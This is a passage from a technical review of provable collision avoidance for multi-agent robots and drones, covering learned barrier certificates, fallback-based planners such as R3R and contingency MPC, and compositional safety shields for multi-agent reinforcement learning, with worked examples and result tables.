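|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 87.7% | 96.5% | 100% |
| 128 | 73.9% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
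| 256 | 52.1% | 88.8% | 98.7% |
| 512 | 31.6% | 77.8% | 96.2% |

In this test, crowding harmed safety much more than it kept drones from reaching their goals. In an average run of GCBF+ with 512 drones, about 114 collided. In a swarm of 64, the symmetric version of GCBF+ kept 98.8% of drones safe, compared with 96.5% for the original. On average, that means fewer than one drone collided per run instead of about two. Symmetry helps the network learn more from its data, but the theorem still assumes a valid function, and Bousias and colleagues state that cooperation still depends on all agents having the same policy.

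### A learned certificate beneath a planner

By 2026, GCBF+ had become a component of larger systems. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for robots with timed tasks, such as visiting three places in a given order. A central planner gives each robot a sequence of goals, and GCBF+ steers the robot towards them and away from other robots. The planner is a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into a plan.

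Earlier planners tended to send robots along similar routes, which led to crowding, deadlocks and collisions. Eappen and colleagues report that more varied plans significantly reduced the collisions. Varying the plans is a practical way to use a learned certificate because it keeps the team out of the dense states where the certificate works worst. The result also confirms that GCBF+ alone does not prevent every collision. GCBF+ is known to deadlock around obstacles, so Eappen and colleagues study large teams only in obstacle-free spaces.

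The theorem also requires the barrier condition to hold at all times, whereas the controller that Eappen and colleagues describe enforces it at each sampling instant. Two agents that approach each other at 1 unit per second get 0.03 units closer in a 0.03-second time step. That is almost a third of the safety distance in the GCBF+ experiments, so a proof for the real controller would need a margin for the movement between updates.

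### What it would take to verify the network

Formal verification would replace samples with a proof that the trained networks satisfy the condition in every state. Zhang and colleagues call this "difficult, if not impossible" and point out that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast for every network, but this does not rule out a proof for a particular one. The paper they cite for the NP-completeness result, *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017), also presents a solver for verifying neural networks.

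The size of the problem is a serious obstacle to verifying GCBF+. For a double integrator moving in two dimensions with 7 neighbours, the most that could occur in its training, the neighbours' relative positions and velocities make up 28 numbers, four per neighbour. A grid with only 10 values for each number would have 10²⁸ points, and rotational symmetry would remove just one of the 28 numbers. A verifier can treat whole regions at once, but it also has to include the neighbours' policies, which depend on the neighbours' goals and on other agents up to 2R away. The attention weights make verification harder still because, unlike the simplest networks, they are not piecewise linear.

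The bound of 440 agents makes the task finite in one respect, since a verifier would not have to consider ever larger teams. It could begin with small groups, but proving that pairs are safe would not prove that larger groups are. The three air taxis studied by Choi and colleagues were safe in every pair and still came too close.

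## Can agents stay safe for ever by always keeping a fallback plan?

An agent that plans ahead can keep one plan that is safe for all future time and replace it only with another such plan. This requires much less than a learned certificate, which has to be correct in every state the team might reach.

Most planners look only a few seconds ahead, which is not enough. Suppose the aircraft from the earlier example, which flies at 20 m/s and has a turning radius of 88 m, holds its altitude and enters a canyon 100 m wide that ends in a rock face after 1 km. Turning back would take 176 m of width, so a crash is certain once the aircraft is inside. But a ten-second plan covers only 200 m, so for the first 40 seconds the aircraft can make a new plan every second, and each one will be free of collisions. When the rock face first appears in a plan, the aircraft is already 800 m past the last point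 where it could have turned away.

The thesis *Unsynchronized Distributed Motion Planning with Safety Guarantees under Second-Order Dynamics* therefore requires a planner's path to be free of collisions for the period the planner considers and not to lead to a state in which a collision is inevitable. Where several agents share a space, other agents can also make a collision inevitable, and they may do so only after an agent has entered a state from which it could still have escaped.

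A fallback is a manoeuvre that ends where the agent can stay for ever. A ground robot can brake and stand still. Jang, Park and Kim (2023), in *Safe and Distributed Multi-Agent Motion Planning under Minimum Speed Constraints*, point out that many planners rely on stopping completely and so cannot keep fixed-wing aircraft safe. An aircraft can circle in a free spot instead. The agent can check an endless fallback with a finite calculation, because it only has to check the route to its resting place or circle and then keep that whole space clear. No circle fits inside the canyon, so a planner that requires a fallback would reject any plan that leads into it.

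Control theorists call a planner recursively feasible if having a valid plan now ensures it will have one at the next step. A fallback makes this easy to prove for a single agent, since the unused part of the old plan is still valid. With several agents, the proof must also show that no other agent's new plan can invalidate the old one.

### From a route to a commitment

R3R, the method of Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, does this for agents that exchange messages within a limited range. Whenever an agent replans, it goes through these steps:

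1. **Nominal plan.** It collects the plans to which its neighbours have committed and plans a route towards its goal.
2. **Fallback.** It chooses a moment to leave that route and adds a fallback from there on. For the Dubins vehicles in the tests, this is a circle in which the vehicle can loiter.
3. **Validity check.** The combined trajectory must avoid all static obstacles, keep the safety distance D from the neighbours' committed trajectories for all time, and stay within a planning radius R_plan of the agent's present position.
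4. **Commitment.** The agent first tries to leave the route as late as possible, then earlier and earlier. It commits to the first version that passes the check and shares it with its neighbours.
5. **No valid plan.** If no version passes, the agent keeps following its old commitment, including the old fallback.

An agent that always finds a new plan before the old one switches to its fallback never has to fly the fallback at all.

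The fallback, check and commitment come from an earlier method for single vehicles called gatekeeper. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) places it between a vehicle's planner and its controller. Gatekeeper takes little computation because it only simulates candidate trajectories forward.

Searching for the latest possible switch to the fallback plan can help an agent make progress. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares gatekeeper with two other filters in a simulated hallway, where a robot must reach a goal past a moving obstacle and can hide in a side pocket. The other filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, which looked up to 10 seconds ahead for a later switch that would still work, the robot hid once and then drove to the goal. All three filters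 kept the robot safe, but the nominal controller ran for 87.5% of the time steps with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% and 28.8% with the others.

Planning with permanent fallbacks is older than R3R. *Safe Distributed Motion Coordination for Second-Order Systems with Different Planning Cycles* (Bekris, Grady and colleagues, 2012) describes robots that communicate with their neighbours to select trajectories that are safe over an infinite horizon, without synchronising their planning. R3R adds a simple formula for how far an agent may plan given its communication range.

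### Three planning radii and a safety distance

An agent can check its plan only against plans it has received. The communication radius R_comm must therefore be large enough that any agent out of range is harmless. R3R requires

R_comm = 3R_plan + D.

To see why, let agent A make a plan now, while agent B follows a plan that it made earlier. Suppose the two plans would bring them closer than D at some future moment. Then one can get from A's present position to B's in four stages:

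- from A's present position to A's position at that future moment, which is at most R_plan;
- from there to B's position at the same moment, which is less than D;
- from there to the place where B made its plan, which is at most R_plan;
- from there to B's present position, which is again at most R_plan.

The agents are therefore less than 3R_plan + D apart now, so A can receive B's plan, and A's validity check rejects the conflict. Two of the radii cover the regions the two plans may use, and the third allows for B's movement since it planned.

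In the simulated city, R_comm was 16.0 and D was 0.5. This gives R_plan = (16.0 − 0.5)/3, or about 5.17, and Vielmetti and colleagues used 5.16. In the worst case, B has flown 5.16 units west since it made its plan and will later loop back to a point 5.16 units east of where it started. A is 15.98 units east of B and plans to fly 5.16 units west. Their plans would bring them exactly 0.5 units apart. If the formula had only two planning radii instead of three, the agents could communicate over just 10.82 units, and A would be too far away to receive B's plan to come back.

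The formula also limits how far an agent can travel on one plan. To travel 100 units, roughly the width of the simulated city, a vehicle must commit to at least 20 plans in succession. The fallback must also fit within the planning radius. The robots in the aisle need 2 m to brake, so under this rule they would have to communicate over at least 6.5 m, although 4.5 m is enough for two of them to stop in time.

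### Why replanning does not break the proof

The argument so far covers one set of plans, but agents have to keep replacing their plans to make progress. The proof that they stay safe uses induction over the moments when an agent joins the team or replans. It shows that after each such moment, in every pair of agents, the one that planned last has checked its plan against the other's current plan.

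At the start there are no agents, so there is nothing to violate. When an agent joins, it must first find a plan that passes the check against all neighbours, and otherwise it may not enter. When an agent already in the team replans, there are two possibilities:

- If it finds a valid plan, it has just checked that plan against the current plans of all its neighbours, and agents out of range are too far away to matter.
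- If it finds none, it keeps its old plan, so nothing changes for any pair.

So the fact still holds after every event, and between events the agents follow plans that are already free of conflicts. An agent doesn't need to know the team's size or what distant agents are doing.

### Two vehicles and one crossing

The induction handles one replanning event at a time. If two agents in communication range replanned at the same moment, neither would have checked the other's new plan. R3R therefore assumes that this never happens.

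Suppose two vehicles are committed to circling in place, each 3 units from the same crossing, one to the west of it and one to the south. They replan at the same moment. Each receives and checks the other's old plan, finds that the crossing will be empty, and commits to flying through it. If their speeds are equal, they collide at the crossing, although both checks were correct for the plans they received. If one vehicle had replanned a moment later, it would have received the other's new plan and kept circling until the crossing was free.

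The agents may still notice the conflict and find another plan in time, but the proof no longer guarantees this. If they find no valid plan, they follow the rule for that case and keep their old commitments, which now lead to a collision.

Vielmetti and colleagues call the assumption mild when messages arrive instantly. Agents could take turns or check again before they commit. In *Robust MADER*, Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) have each agent publish its trajectory in two steps and run a delay check, which also addresses late messages. They report that their planner always generated collision-free trajectories, while the next best asynchronous method succeeded in 83% of cases.

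Besides instant messages of any size, R3R's proof depends on other assumptions that are just as important. Every pair of agents within R_comm must be able to communicate, but in a real city a building could block the signal between two drones even when they are close. Agents must also know the static obstacles in advance and follow their committed trajectories exactly. Finally, every agent must obey the protocol. A vehicle that announces no plan can fly into another's loitering circle, because that circle is safe for ever only against the plans its owner has checked.

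### What R3R's tests can show

Vielmetti and colleagues tested R3R in nine scenarios: two in which vehicles swap places, five in a city-like map and two in the floor plan of an office called Willow Garage. The five clean runs per scenario mentioned at the start make a total of 45. Every vehicle reached its goal except in the largest scenario, with 128 vehicles, where 3% failed because a group blocked each other in a crowded area until time ran out. Their fallback plans kept them safe but did not get them moving again, a problem that a later section discusses.

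The method is also fast. With 32 vehicles in the city, an agent had 4.7 neighbours on average when it replanned, and each replanning step took 1.4 milliseconds. The amount of computation depends on how many agents are nearby, not on the size of the team. But in denser crowds, agents more often fail to find a new valid plan and have to keep the old one.

The predictive controller that Vielmetti and colleagues ran for comparison has no permanent fallback. The table shows its safety rate at three communication radii:

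| Agents | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 14 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 16 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

The failures are like the canyon case, where a short plan can look safe until no way out is left. A longer communication radius helped because the agents learned of each other earlier, but with 16 agents even a radius of 10 did not prevent every collision.

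These figures show that hard constraints over a short horizon are not enough. They do not measure how much safer R3R is under equal conditions, because the controller ran in an empty space with radii of 1 to 10, while R3R's city tests used obstacles and a radius of 16. R3R might not have been able to run at the shorter radii. The vehicles in the city turn in a circle of radius 0.25, so a vehicle that starts circling immediately gets up to 0.5 units from where it began. With D = 0.5, R3R needs a communication radius of at least 2, and a radius of exactly 2 leaves no room to fly forward. The controller's rates are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests eight runs per setting, and the difference between three and six safe runs out of eight could easily be due to chance.

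### A predictive controller with a way out

A predictive controller can have a permanent fallback too. In *Model Predictive Control for Multi-Agent Systems under Limited Communication* (Saccani, Fagiano and colleagues, 2023), each agent computes two trajectories at every step. The tracking trajectory heads for the goal and is planned as if no new neighbours will appear. The safe trajectory ends at a standstill inside a region around the agent where no agent out of communication range can interfere. Both trajectories must begin with the same control input, and the agent applies only that input before computing both again. If a new neighbour then makes the tracking trajectory unsafe, the agent can still follow the rest of the safe one.

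In their arrangement, the communication radius is only two planning radii plus the safety distance. They avoid the third radius by limiting how far the safe trajectory can move in each step, which keeps its total length within one planning radius. Wherever the agent is on that trajectory, the rest of it lies within one planning radius of the agent's current position. The same is true of a robot braking in a straight line, so 4.5 m is enough in the aisle. An aircraft that circles for ever keeps returning to places it has left, so it needs the third radius.

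All agents that can communicate, directly or through others, form a cluster and solve one joint problem at each step. The drawback is that in a crowd, a chain of neighbours may link the whole team, and the calculation then involves everyone. Saccani and colleagues simulated eight vehicles crossing an intersection.

### Fallbacks that nobody needs to announce

If a fixed rule determines each agent's fallback plan from its position and velocity, its neighbours can work out the plan without receiving a message. Schildbach (2025), in *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, uses the simplest such rule, braking to a stop in a straight line. Each robot calculates its own braking path and that of every other robot. For each other robot and each future time step, it places a plane halfway between their predicted positions, then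 shifts the plane towards itself by its radius. It may choose any control that would leave it with a braking path on its own side of all these planes.

This extends buffered Voronoi cells to robots with momentum by dividing the space at each moment of the braking manoeuvre until both robots have stopped. If all robots follow the rule, their new braking paths never conflict. Braking therefore remains a valid choice at the next step, and by induction at every later step.

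The proof assumes identical robots, exact measurements, synchronised clocks and no disturbances. It compares positions only at the time steps, so a real system would need some margin for the movement in between. Every robot measures all the others, although Schildbach suggests that pairs can ignore each other beyond roughly twice the braking distance from top speed. That distance would be 3 m in his simulations, but it leaves out the size of the robots and their movement during a time step. Two of his robots meeting head-on at 3 m/s need 6.2 m between their centres. In his two examples with five robots, the robots never collided but sometimes blocked each other.

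### Safe sets in place of shared plans

Bisecting planes work for Schildbach's linear motion model, with one prescribed way of braking. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, May 2026) covers nonlinear models and lets an agent choose its own fallback. MPC stands for model predictive control, and a contingency plan is a fallback.

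Each agent has a safe set, a ball large enough for the agent to come to rest without any part of its body leaving it. Every agent knows the rule for calculating any agent's ball from that agent's state. As in the method of Saccani and colleagues, an agent computes a nominal trajectory and a fallback that share their first control. The fallback must stay inside the agent's ball and end at rest there. If no two balls overlap, agents following their fallbacks can't collide, so they don't need to know which fallback a neighbour has chosen.

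The balls have to move with the agents, and two that were separate could overlap after moving. After each step, every agent therefore calculates a candidate ball from its new state and applies a rule that the paper calls "freeze or shift". The agent keeps its old ball if the candidate overlaps another agent's current or candidate ball, and otherwise adopts the candidate.

This keeps every pair of balls separate:

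- If both agents freeze, their old balls were already separate.
- If one freezes and the other shifts, the agent that shifted has checked its new ball against the other's old one.
- If both shift, they have checked their candidates against each other.

The agents all update at the same moment, which would invalidate R3R's proof. Simultaneous updates cause no problem here because each agent checks against both balls that a neighbour might have next.

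An agent's fallback must also still fit after the ball moves. The optimisation therefore requires that, at each step of the fallback, the remaining part fits inside the ball the agent would have at that step. At the next step, the rest of the old fallback is valid whether the ball froze or shifted. Studt and Schildbach use this to prove that every agent's problem always has a solution and that no agents collide, provided that they start with separate balls and feasible fallbacks. Since the old fallback is a solution, an agent could also follow it if its solver failed to find a new one.

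The paper also proves that a cost attached to the fallback plan never increases, so each agent settles relative to the resting place it has selected. That place may differ from its goal if another agent is in the way.

### What agents pay for silence

The simulated robots have a radius of 0.2 m, a top speed of 3 m/s and an acceleration limit of 3.5 m/s². Each robot's ball has a radius of about 1.8 m at full speed, so two robots need 3.6 m between their centres for both balls to keep moving with them. That is close to the distance they need to brake when they meet head-on. But the ball extends equally in all directions, so the same distance applies when they drive side by side. If they are 2 m apart, they can travel together at no more than about 2 m/s, even though they would never get closer. Agents that share their plans, as in R3R, could drive side by side at full speed.

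Each agent must also solve a generally non-convex optimisation problem at every step, which is harder than solving the quadratic program of a barrier filter. The proof assumes an exact motion model, and the authors leave disturbances, sensor noise and delays to future work. There were no collisions in the simulations, which covered up to 20 robots, a narrow passage and a run in which three robots joined and one left. However, all the simulations used double integrators, so they did not test the nonlinear case that the theory allows.

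The biggest problem for agents with limited sensors is that every agent must measure the current states of all the others, not just its neighbours, and remember their balls from the previous step. For example, suppose robot B freezes its ball because of robot C, which robot A cannot see. A assumes that B's ball has moved. One step later, A checks its own candidate against a ball that B never adopted, and may claim space in which B still plans to stop.

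Studt and Schildbach face a similar problem when a robot joins, because the newcomer doesn't know which balls the others have frozen. For each robot that has frozen its ball, the newcomer draws a ball around that robot's present position, large enough to contain any ball that robot could have kept. With the simulation's values, the larger ball has a radius of about 3.4 m. If the newcomer finds no free place, it has to wait.

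The same bound would allow a rule based on local observation alone. If each robot shifted its ball only when the candidate was clear of these larger balls around all its neighbours, it could ignore every robot more than about 5.2 m away. But even a barely moving robot could not shift its ball while a neighbour was within 3.6 m, so robots on a moderately crowded floor would come to a standstill. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing*, mentioned at the start, claims a guarantee that doesn't require robots to see the whole team.

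## When can a central safety rule be split into local ones?

The fallback methods reserve stretches of continuous space, so their proofs rely on geometry. If agents instead step between grid cells and choose from a short list of actions, the number of joint states is finite and a computer can check them one by one.

A joint action consists of one action for each agent. A central shield lists the safe joint actions for every joint state. An action that avoids a collision now may still lead into a dead end like the canyon, so the calculation has to look further ahead:

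1. Start with all joint states that contain no collision.
2. Remove every state in which each joint action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.

In every remaining state, at least one joint action is certain to lead to another remaining state. The shield allows exactly those joint actions. The remaining states correspond to the forward-invariant set in a barrier proof. If actions have random outcomes, the calculation treats every outcome with a non-zero probability as possible, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

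A central shield soon becomes too large to compute. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have about 10²⁰ joint states, and if each robot has five actions, there are almost ten million joint actions in each state. In operation, a central shield also needs a component that observes the whole team and approves its actions together. A local shield would let each agent choose its actions by itself.

### Two robots and one empty cell

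Two robots stand on either side of an empty cell. Each can wait or go into the cell.

| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 waits** | Safe | Safe |
| **Robot 1 goes** | Safe | Collision |

A local rule gives each of two robots its own set of allowed actions. Because neither robot knows which action the other will pick, every combination of allowed actions must be safe. If both sets contain "go", the robots may both go at once and collide, so one set must exclude "go". Removing it from robot 2's set prevents the collision but also rules out the safe case in which robot 1 waits and robot 2 goes.

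In general, a set of safe joint actions splits into local rules without loss only if any mixture of two safe joint actions, with each robot's action taken from either one, is also safe. That condition fails here. Robot 1 can safely go while robot 2 waits, and robot 2 can safely go while robot 1 waits, but mixing these two joint actions can make both robots go and collide.

If every robot observes the whole joint state, a safe local rule exists wherever a central one does, because the robots can agree in advance on one safe joint action for each state. This leaves them no freedom to pursue their goals, so the aim is to find a rule that gives up as little freedom as possible. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same three-out-of-four example and suppose the team does best when robot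 1 goes. A rule that allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does would keep both robots waiting, but robot 1 can go if robot 2 is committed to waiting.

The right of way can switch between the two robots based on anything they both observe, such as a shared clock.

### When the robots observe different things

Write S(q) for the set of safe joint actions in joint state q, and L_i(o_i) for the actions that agent i may take when it observes o_i. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, require that for every reachable state q, and all observations that the agents could have in it,

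L_1(o_1) × L_2(o_2) × … × L_n(o_n) ⊆ S(q),

and that none of the local sets is empty. The left-hand side stands for all combinations of the agents' choices. An agent that observes the same thing in two states has the same set of actions in both, and that set has to be safe in both.

Suppose a shelf hides robot 2 from robot 1. Robot 1 must then follow the same rule whether or not robot 2 is there. Either robot 1 always waits, even when it is alone, or robot 2 always yields at that cell.

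A central safety rule can sometimes be split into local ones even if only one agent knows which state the system is in. Melcer and colleagues describe two agents that must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, where only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If agent 2's action is fixed in advance, agent 1 can choose the same action or the opposite one, depending on the state.

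Such a solution may not exist if waiting is also dangerous. Suppose a runaway cart is about to roll into one of the two robots from behind, and the empty cell between them is the only way out. If the cart is behind robot 1, robot 1 must go and robot 2 must wait. If it is behind robot 2, the roles reverse. A central computer that sees the cart can handle either case. But if neither robot can see the cart, each has to use the same rule in both cases, and no joint action is safe in both. If each robot instead goes with probability one half, independently of the other, they choose the safe joint action only one time in four, and no other pair of independent probabilities does better in both cases.

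Each robot now has a sensor that sees past the other robot but not behind itself. If there is always a cart, the robot that sees it can wait while the other goes. But if there may be no cart, this rule fails. A robot that sees no cart must still go, because there may be one behind it, so when there is no cart both robots go and collide. A safe local rule exists for any two of the three cases (a cart behind one robot, a cart behind the other, or no cart) but not for all three, so a designer cannot just compare situations two at a time.

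### One shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, made the calculation smaller by dividing up the map. They began with a central shield for agents that learn by trial and error. When the agents propose an unsafe joint action, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. The shield needs only a coarse model. For two robots in a corridor, the model needs to include only the distance between them and how each joint action changes it. Even so, the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

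Their factored version gives each block of the floor, such as 3 × 3 cells, its own shield. To cross into the next block, a robot needs permission from its current shield to leave and from the next shield to join. Otherwise it stays where it is. Because the next shield may refuse, the current one keeps other robots out of the robot's cell until that robot has left. The size of each shield depends on the largest number of robots it can handle at once, not on the size of the team.

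Inside a block, the shield still checks the joint action of all the robots, so they have to share their states and proposed actions. The method also relies on a default action that is always safe, such as staying put, and a robot with momentum has no such action.

In two simulated layouts with four agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues counted about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes without shields, and none with them. Raising the collision penalty on the grid maps without shields still left some collisions, and on two maps, agents trained with one of the learning methods stopped reaching their targets to avoid the penalty. On one map, the average reward was 38 with the shield split into regions, compared with 74 with the central shield.

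Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factored shields save computation only if very few agents ever interact. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* proposes shields that merge and split as the situation changes. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a related version checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it does not guarantee safety for all time.

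### Adding one action at a time

In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to turn any central shield into separate shields that need no messages. For each state, their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add further actions for one agent at a time. For the two robots at the empty cell, it could run like this:

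1. It starts with both robots waiting.
2. It considers letting robot 1 go. The only new combination is "robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits", which is safe, so it adds the action.
3. It considers letting robot 2 go. This would also allow both to go at once, so it rejects the action.

Robot 1 now has the right of way. If the algorithm had considered robot 2 first, robot 2 would have it.

The algorithm also rejects any action that would leave a robot unable to determine the shield's next state. This second condition matters for shields with memory. Suppose a shield makes the robots take turns and passes the turn on whenever a robot has used the cell. If robot 2 can't observe whether robot 1 went, it can't determine whose turn is next. The robots' separate copies of the shield could then differ on whose turn it is, and both might allow "go".

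The local shields are no stricter than the central shield if it already meets both conditions; otherwise they are stricter but still safe. The proof assumes that every agent can work out the same safety-relevant information, which in the tests was the agents' relative positions. Agents therefore do not need to exchange messages about their actions, but they still need to have this information in common.

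In grid-world tests reported in a poster by Melcer (2024), agents with local shields performed about as well as agents with a central one. The shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation, including in a task with momentum, while agents without a shield had thousands during training.

### Searching all the states together

The 2024 method does not assume a shared view. It requires a finite model of the environment and a list of what each agent may observe in each state. Without a shared view, a choice in one state can restrict what agents may do in other states, as the three cart cases show, so splitting the rule separately for each state is not enough.

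Melcer and colleagues first find all the maximal ways to split the central set in each state. At the empty cell there are two, one for each robot that could have the right of way. They then write the whole problem as a logical formula with three requirements:

- The shield uses one of these splits in every state.
- If the chosen split forbids an agent's action in some state, the agent may not take that action under any observation it could have there.
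- Every observation leaves the agent with at least one action.

A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for a combination of splits that meets all three. The problem is NP-complete, like the verification of neural networks, but modern solvers often handle very large formulas. Melcer and colleagues report that their shields prevented safety violations in more kinds of environment than earlier methods could handle, and that in many of these environments the agents did their tasks just as well.

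They also point out that designing controllers for agents with different observations is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. That result concerns controllers that can use their whole history. If shields use only the current observation, and there are finitely many observations and actions, then there are finitely many possible shields and a computer could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many, since an agent with 20 observations and five actions already has about 10³⁰ possible local rules.

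The method can fail to find a shield even when one exists, partly because it looks for a split in every reachable state. A central shield would let both robots approach the empty cell with a cart nearby, because a central computer could still get them out. Local shields cannot handle that state, but a stricter local rule might keep one of the robots away from the cell.

### Relying on what others have promised

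Brorholt and colleagues use no central shield. Their main example is a line of cars, much like the convoy in the aisle. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Once a second it chooses to brake at 2 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² or keep its speed. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m.

A car in the middle cannot have a shield that guarantees the gap ahead stays within these limits. The car behind might crash into it, and in the model a damaged car comes to a halt, so it can no longer control that gap.

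The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from the verification of computer programs. Each component guarantees something, and later components may assume it:

1. The rearmost car has nothing behind it. Its shield guarantees the gap ahead without any assumptions.
2. The next car assumes that guarantee, so its own calculation can leave out crashes from behind. Its shield then guarantees the next gap.
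3. The argument continues car by car to the front.

The follower in each pair takes on the whole duty of avoiding a collision, whereas the robots in the earlier convoy split it equally.

If each robot at the empty cell assumed that the other would prevent a collision, both could enter it and collide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let an agent rely only on promises that come earlier in a fixed order.

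Each local shield considers only three variables. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local ones took 3 seconds. With the full 200 m gap, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and every controlled car in a line of ten could use a copy of it.

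The shielded cars had no safety violations during evaluation. A standard learning method without a shield found a policy that kept the cars closer together by accepting the risk of a crash. Each policy's score is the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, and lower is better. The best shielded policy scored 26,435, or about 29 m per gap, and the best unshielded one scored 16,854, or less than 19 m per gap.

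The designer must write the promises by hand, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". A fixed order also rules out cases where agents depend on each other.

Adalat and colleagues remove the fixed order. Their program tries many sets of promises, called contracts, and checks each as a whole. It accepts a contract if the promises together imply the safety rule and if, from the starting state, every combination of allowed actions always leads to another state where the same holds. Circular assumptions do no harm because the program tests the combined behaviour directly instead of trusting each promise in turn. The drawback is that the check goes back to using the joint state.

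In one of their six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the holders could step off at any time, the runner's shield would have to keep it out of the doorways. Once the holders promise to stay, the runner can go through.

Ordinary local shields require each agent's actions to be safe whatever its teammates do. In three of the environments, no such shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. In the largest tests, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and accepted up to 390. Where ordinary local shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward, and their results approached those of a centrally controlled team.

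### Remembering earlier observations

Two situations that look the same now may have looked different a moment ago. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give local shields a memory to help tell such situations apart. These processes are a standard model of teams in which each agent receives only its own observations and actions can have random outcomes.

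The designer describes the sets of states the team may safely move through, including any branches and loops. A program turns this description into one shield per agent. Each agent tracks all the situations consistent with what it has observed so far, and may take only actions suitable in every one of them.

In the simplest example, two robots observe nothing that changes as they move, so a shield without memory would have to allow the same actions at every step. But both robots know where they started and can count steps, so the designer can specify three successive safe arrangements that bring them to their targets. Memory would not help with the unseen cart, because neither robot has observed anything that reveals the cart's location.

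Yang and Yoshida tested their shields on small grids with robots that choose at random among the allowed actions. The table shows results for a less restrictive shield on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacle cells. The observation radius is measured in cells.

| Robots | Observation radius | Shield failed | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
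| 3 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Without a shield, the robots collided in 72.7% of runs with two robots and 96.9% with three. With the shield there were no collisions, but in some runs the shield failed, meaning it could not offer any set of actions guaranteed to be safe. A real robot would still have to act then, so those runs are not evidence of safety. A more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the robots in place, and they reached the targets in at most 5.5% of runs on this grid.

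The method can also measure this risk in advance. A program called PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of a shield failure or an unsafe state across all policies the agents could follow. For the two robots that count steps, all these probabilities were zero.

Giving agents memory takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets of possible situations can grow exponentially with the number of situations. The tests covered at most three robots and a 5 × 5 grid. The same growth affects a single agent with limited sensors. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the agent's environment into smaller parts and reports shields for environments 100 times as large as earlier methods could handle.

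### From the grid to the floor

The methods differ in the model they need and in what makes the calculation grow:

| Method | Model needed | What makes computation grow | Guarantee within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields for regions (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Coarse model of each region | Number of agents allowed in one region | Certain |
| Splitting state by state (Melcer and colleagues, 2022) | A central shield and a shared view | Number of agents, through the central shield | Certain |
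| Satisfiability search (Melcer and colleagues, 2024) | Finite model with each agent's observations | The central shield, plus an NP-complete search | Certain if the search succeeds |
| Ordered promises (Brorholt and colleagues) | Finite model and hand-written promises | Number of variables that one agent observes | Certain |
| Joint contracts (Adalat and colleagues) | Finite model of the whole team | Joint states and number of contracts | Certain |
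| Shields with memory (Yang and Yoshida) | Finite model, observations and a hand-written description | Sets of situations an agent considers possible | Certain only if no failure can occur; otherwise bounds on the probability |

In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn shields for teams for which neither a model nor a safety rule is available, but their agents observe the full state.

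Even a guarantee that is certain within a model applies to real robots only as far as the model matches reality. Yang and Yoshida count a collision only when two robots end a step in the same cell, so two robots in neighbouring cells could swap places. On a real floor, they would drive into each other. The corridor rule of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues forbids such swaps.

Even without swaps, a step that the grid model counts as safe can bring the physical robots too close together. Suppose the cells are 1 m wide and the robots must keep 0.8 m between their centres. One robot leaves a cell to the north while another enters it from the west at the same speed. They never share a cell, but halfway through the step their centres are only 0.71 m apart. To prevent this, the model would need a rule against entering a cell at a right angle to the path of a robot leaving it in the same step.

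## What happens when observations are wrong, late or missing?

A safety proof usually assumes that each agent knows its neighbours' exact current positions. Real measurements are slightly wrong and always slightly old. If the error and delay have known limits, a designer can compensate by adding extra distance between agents.

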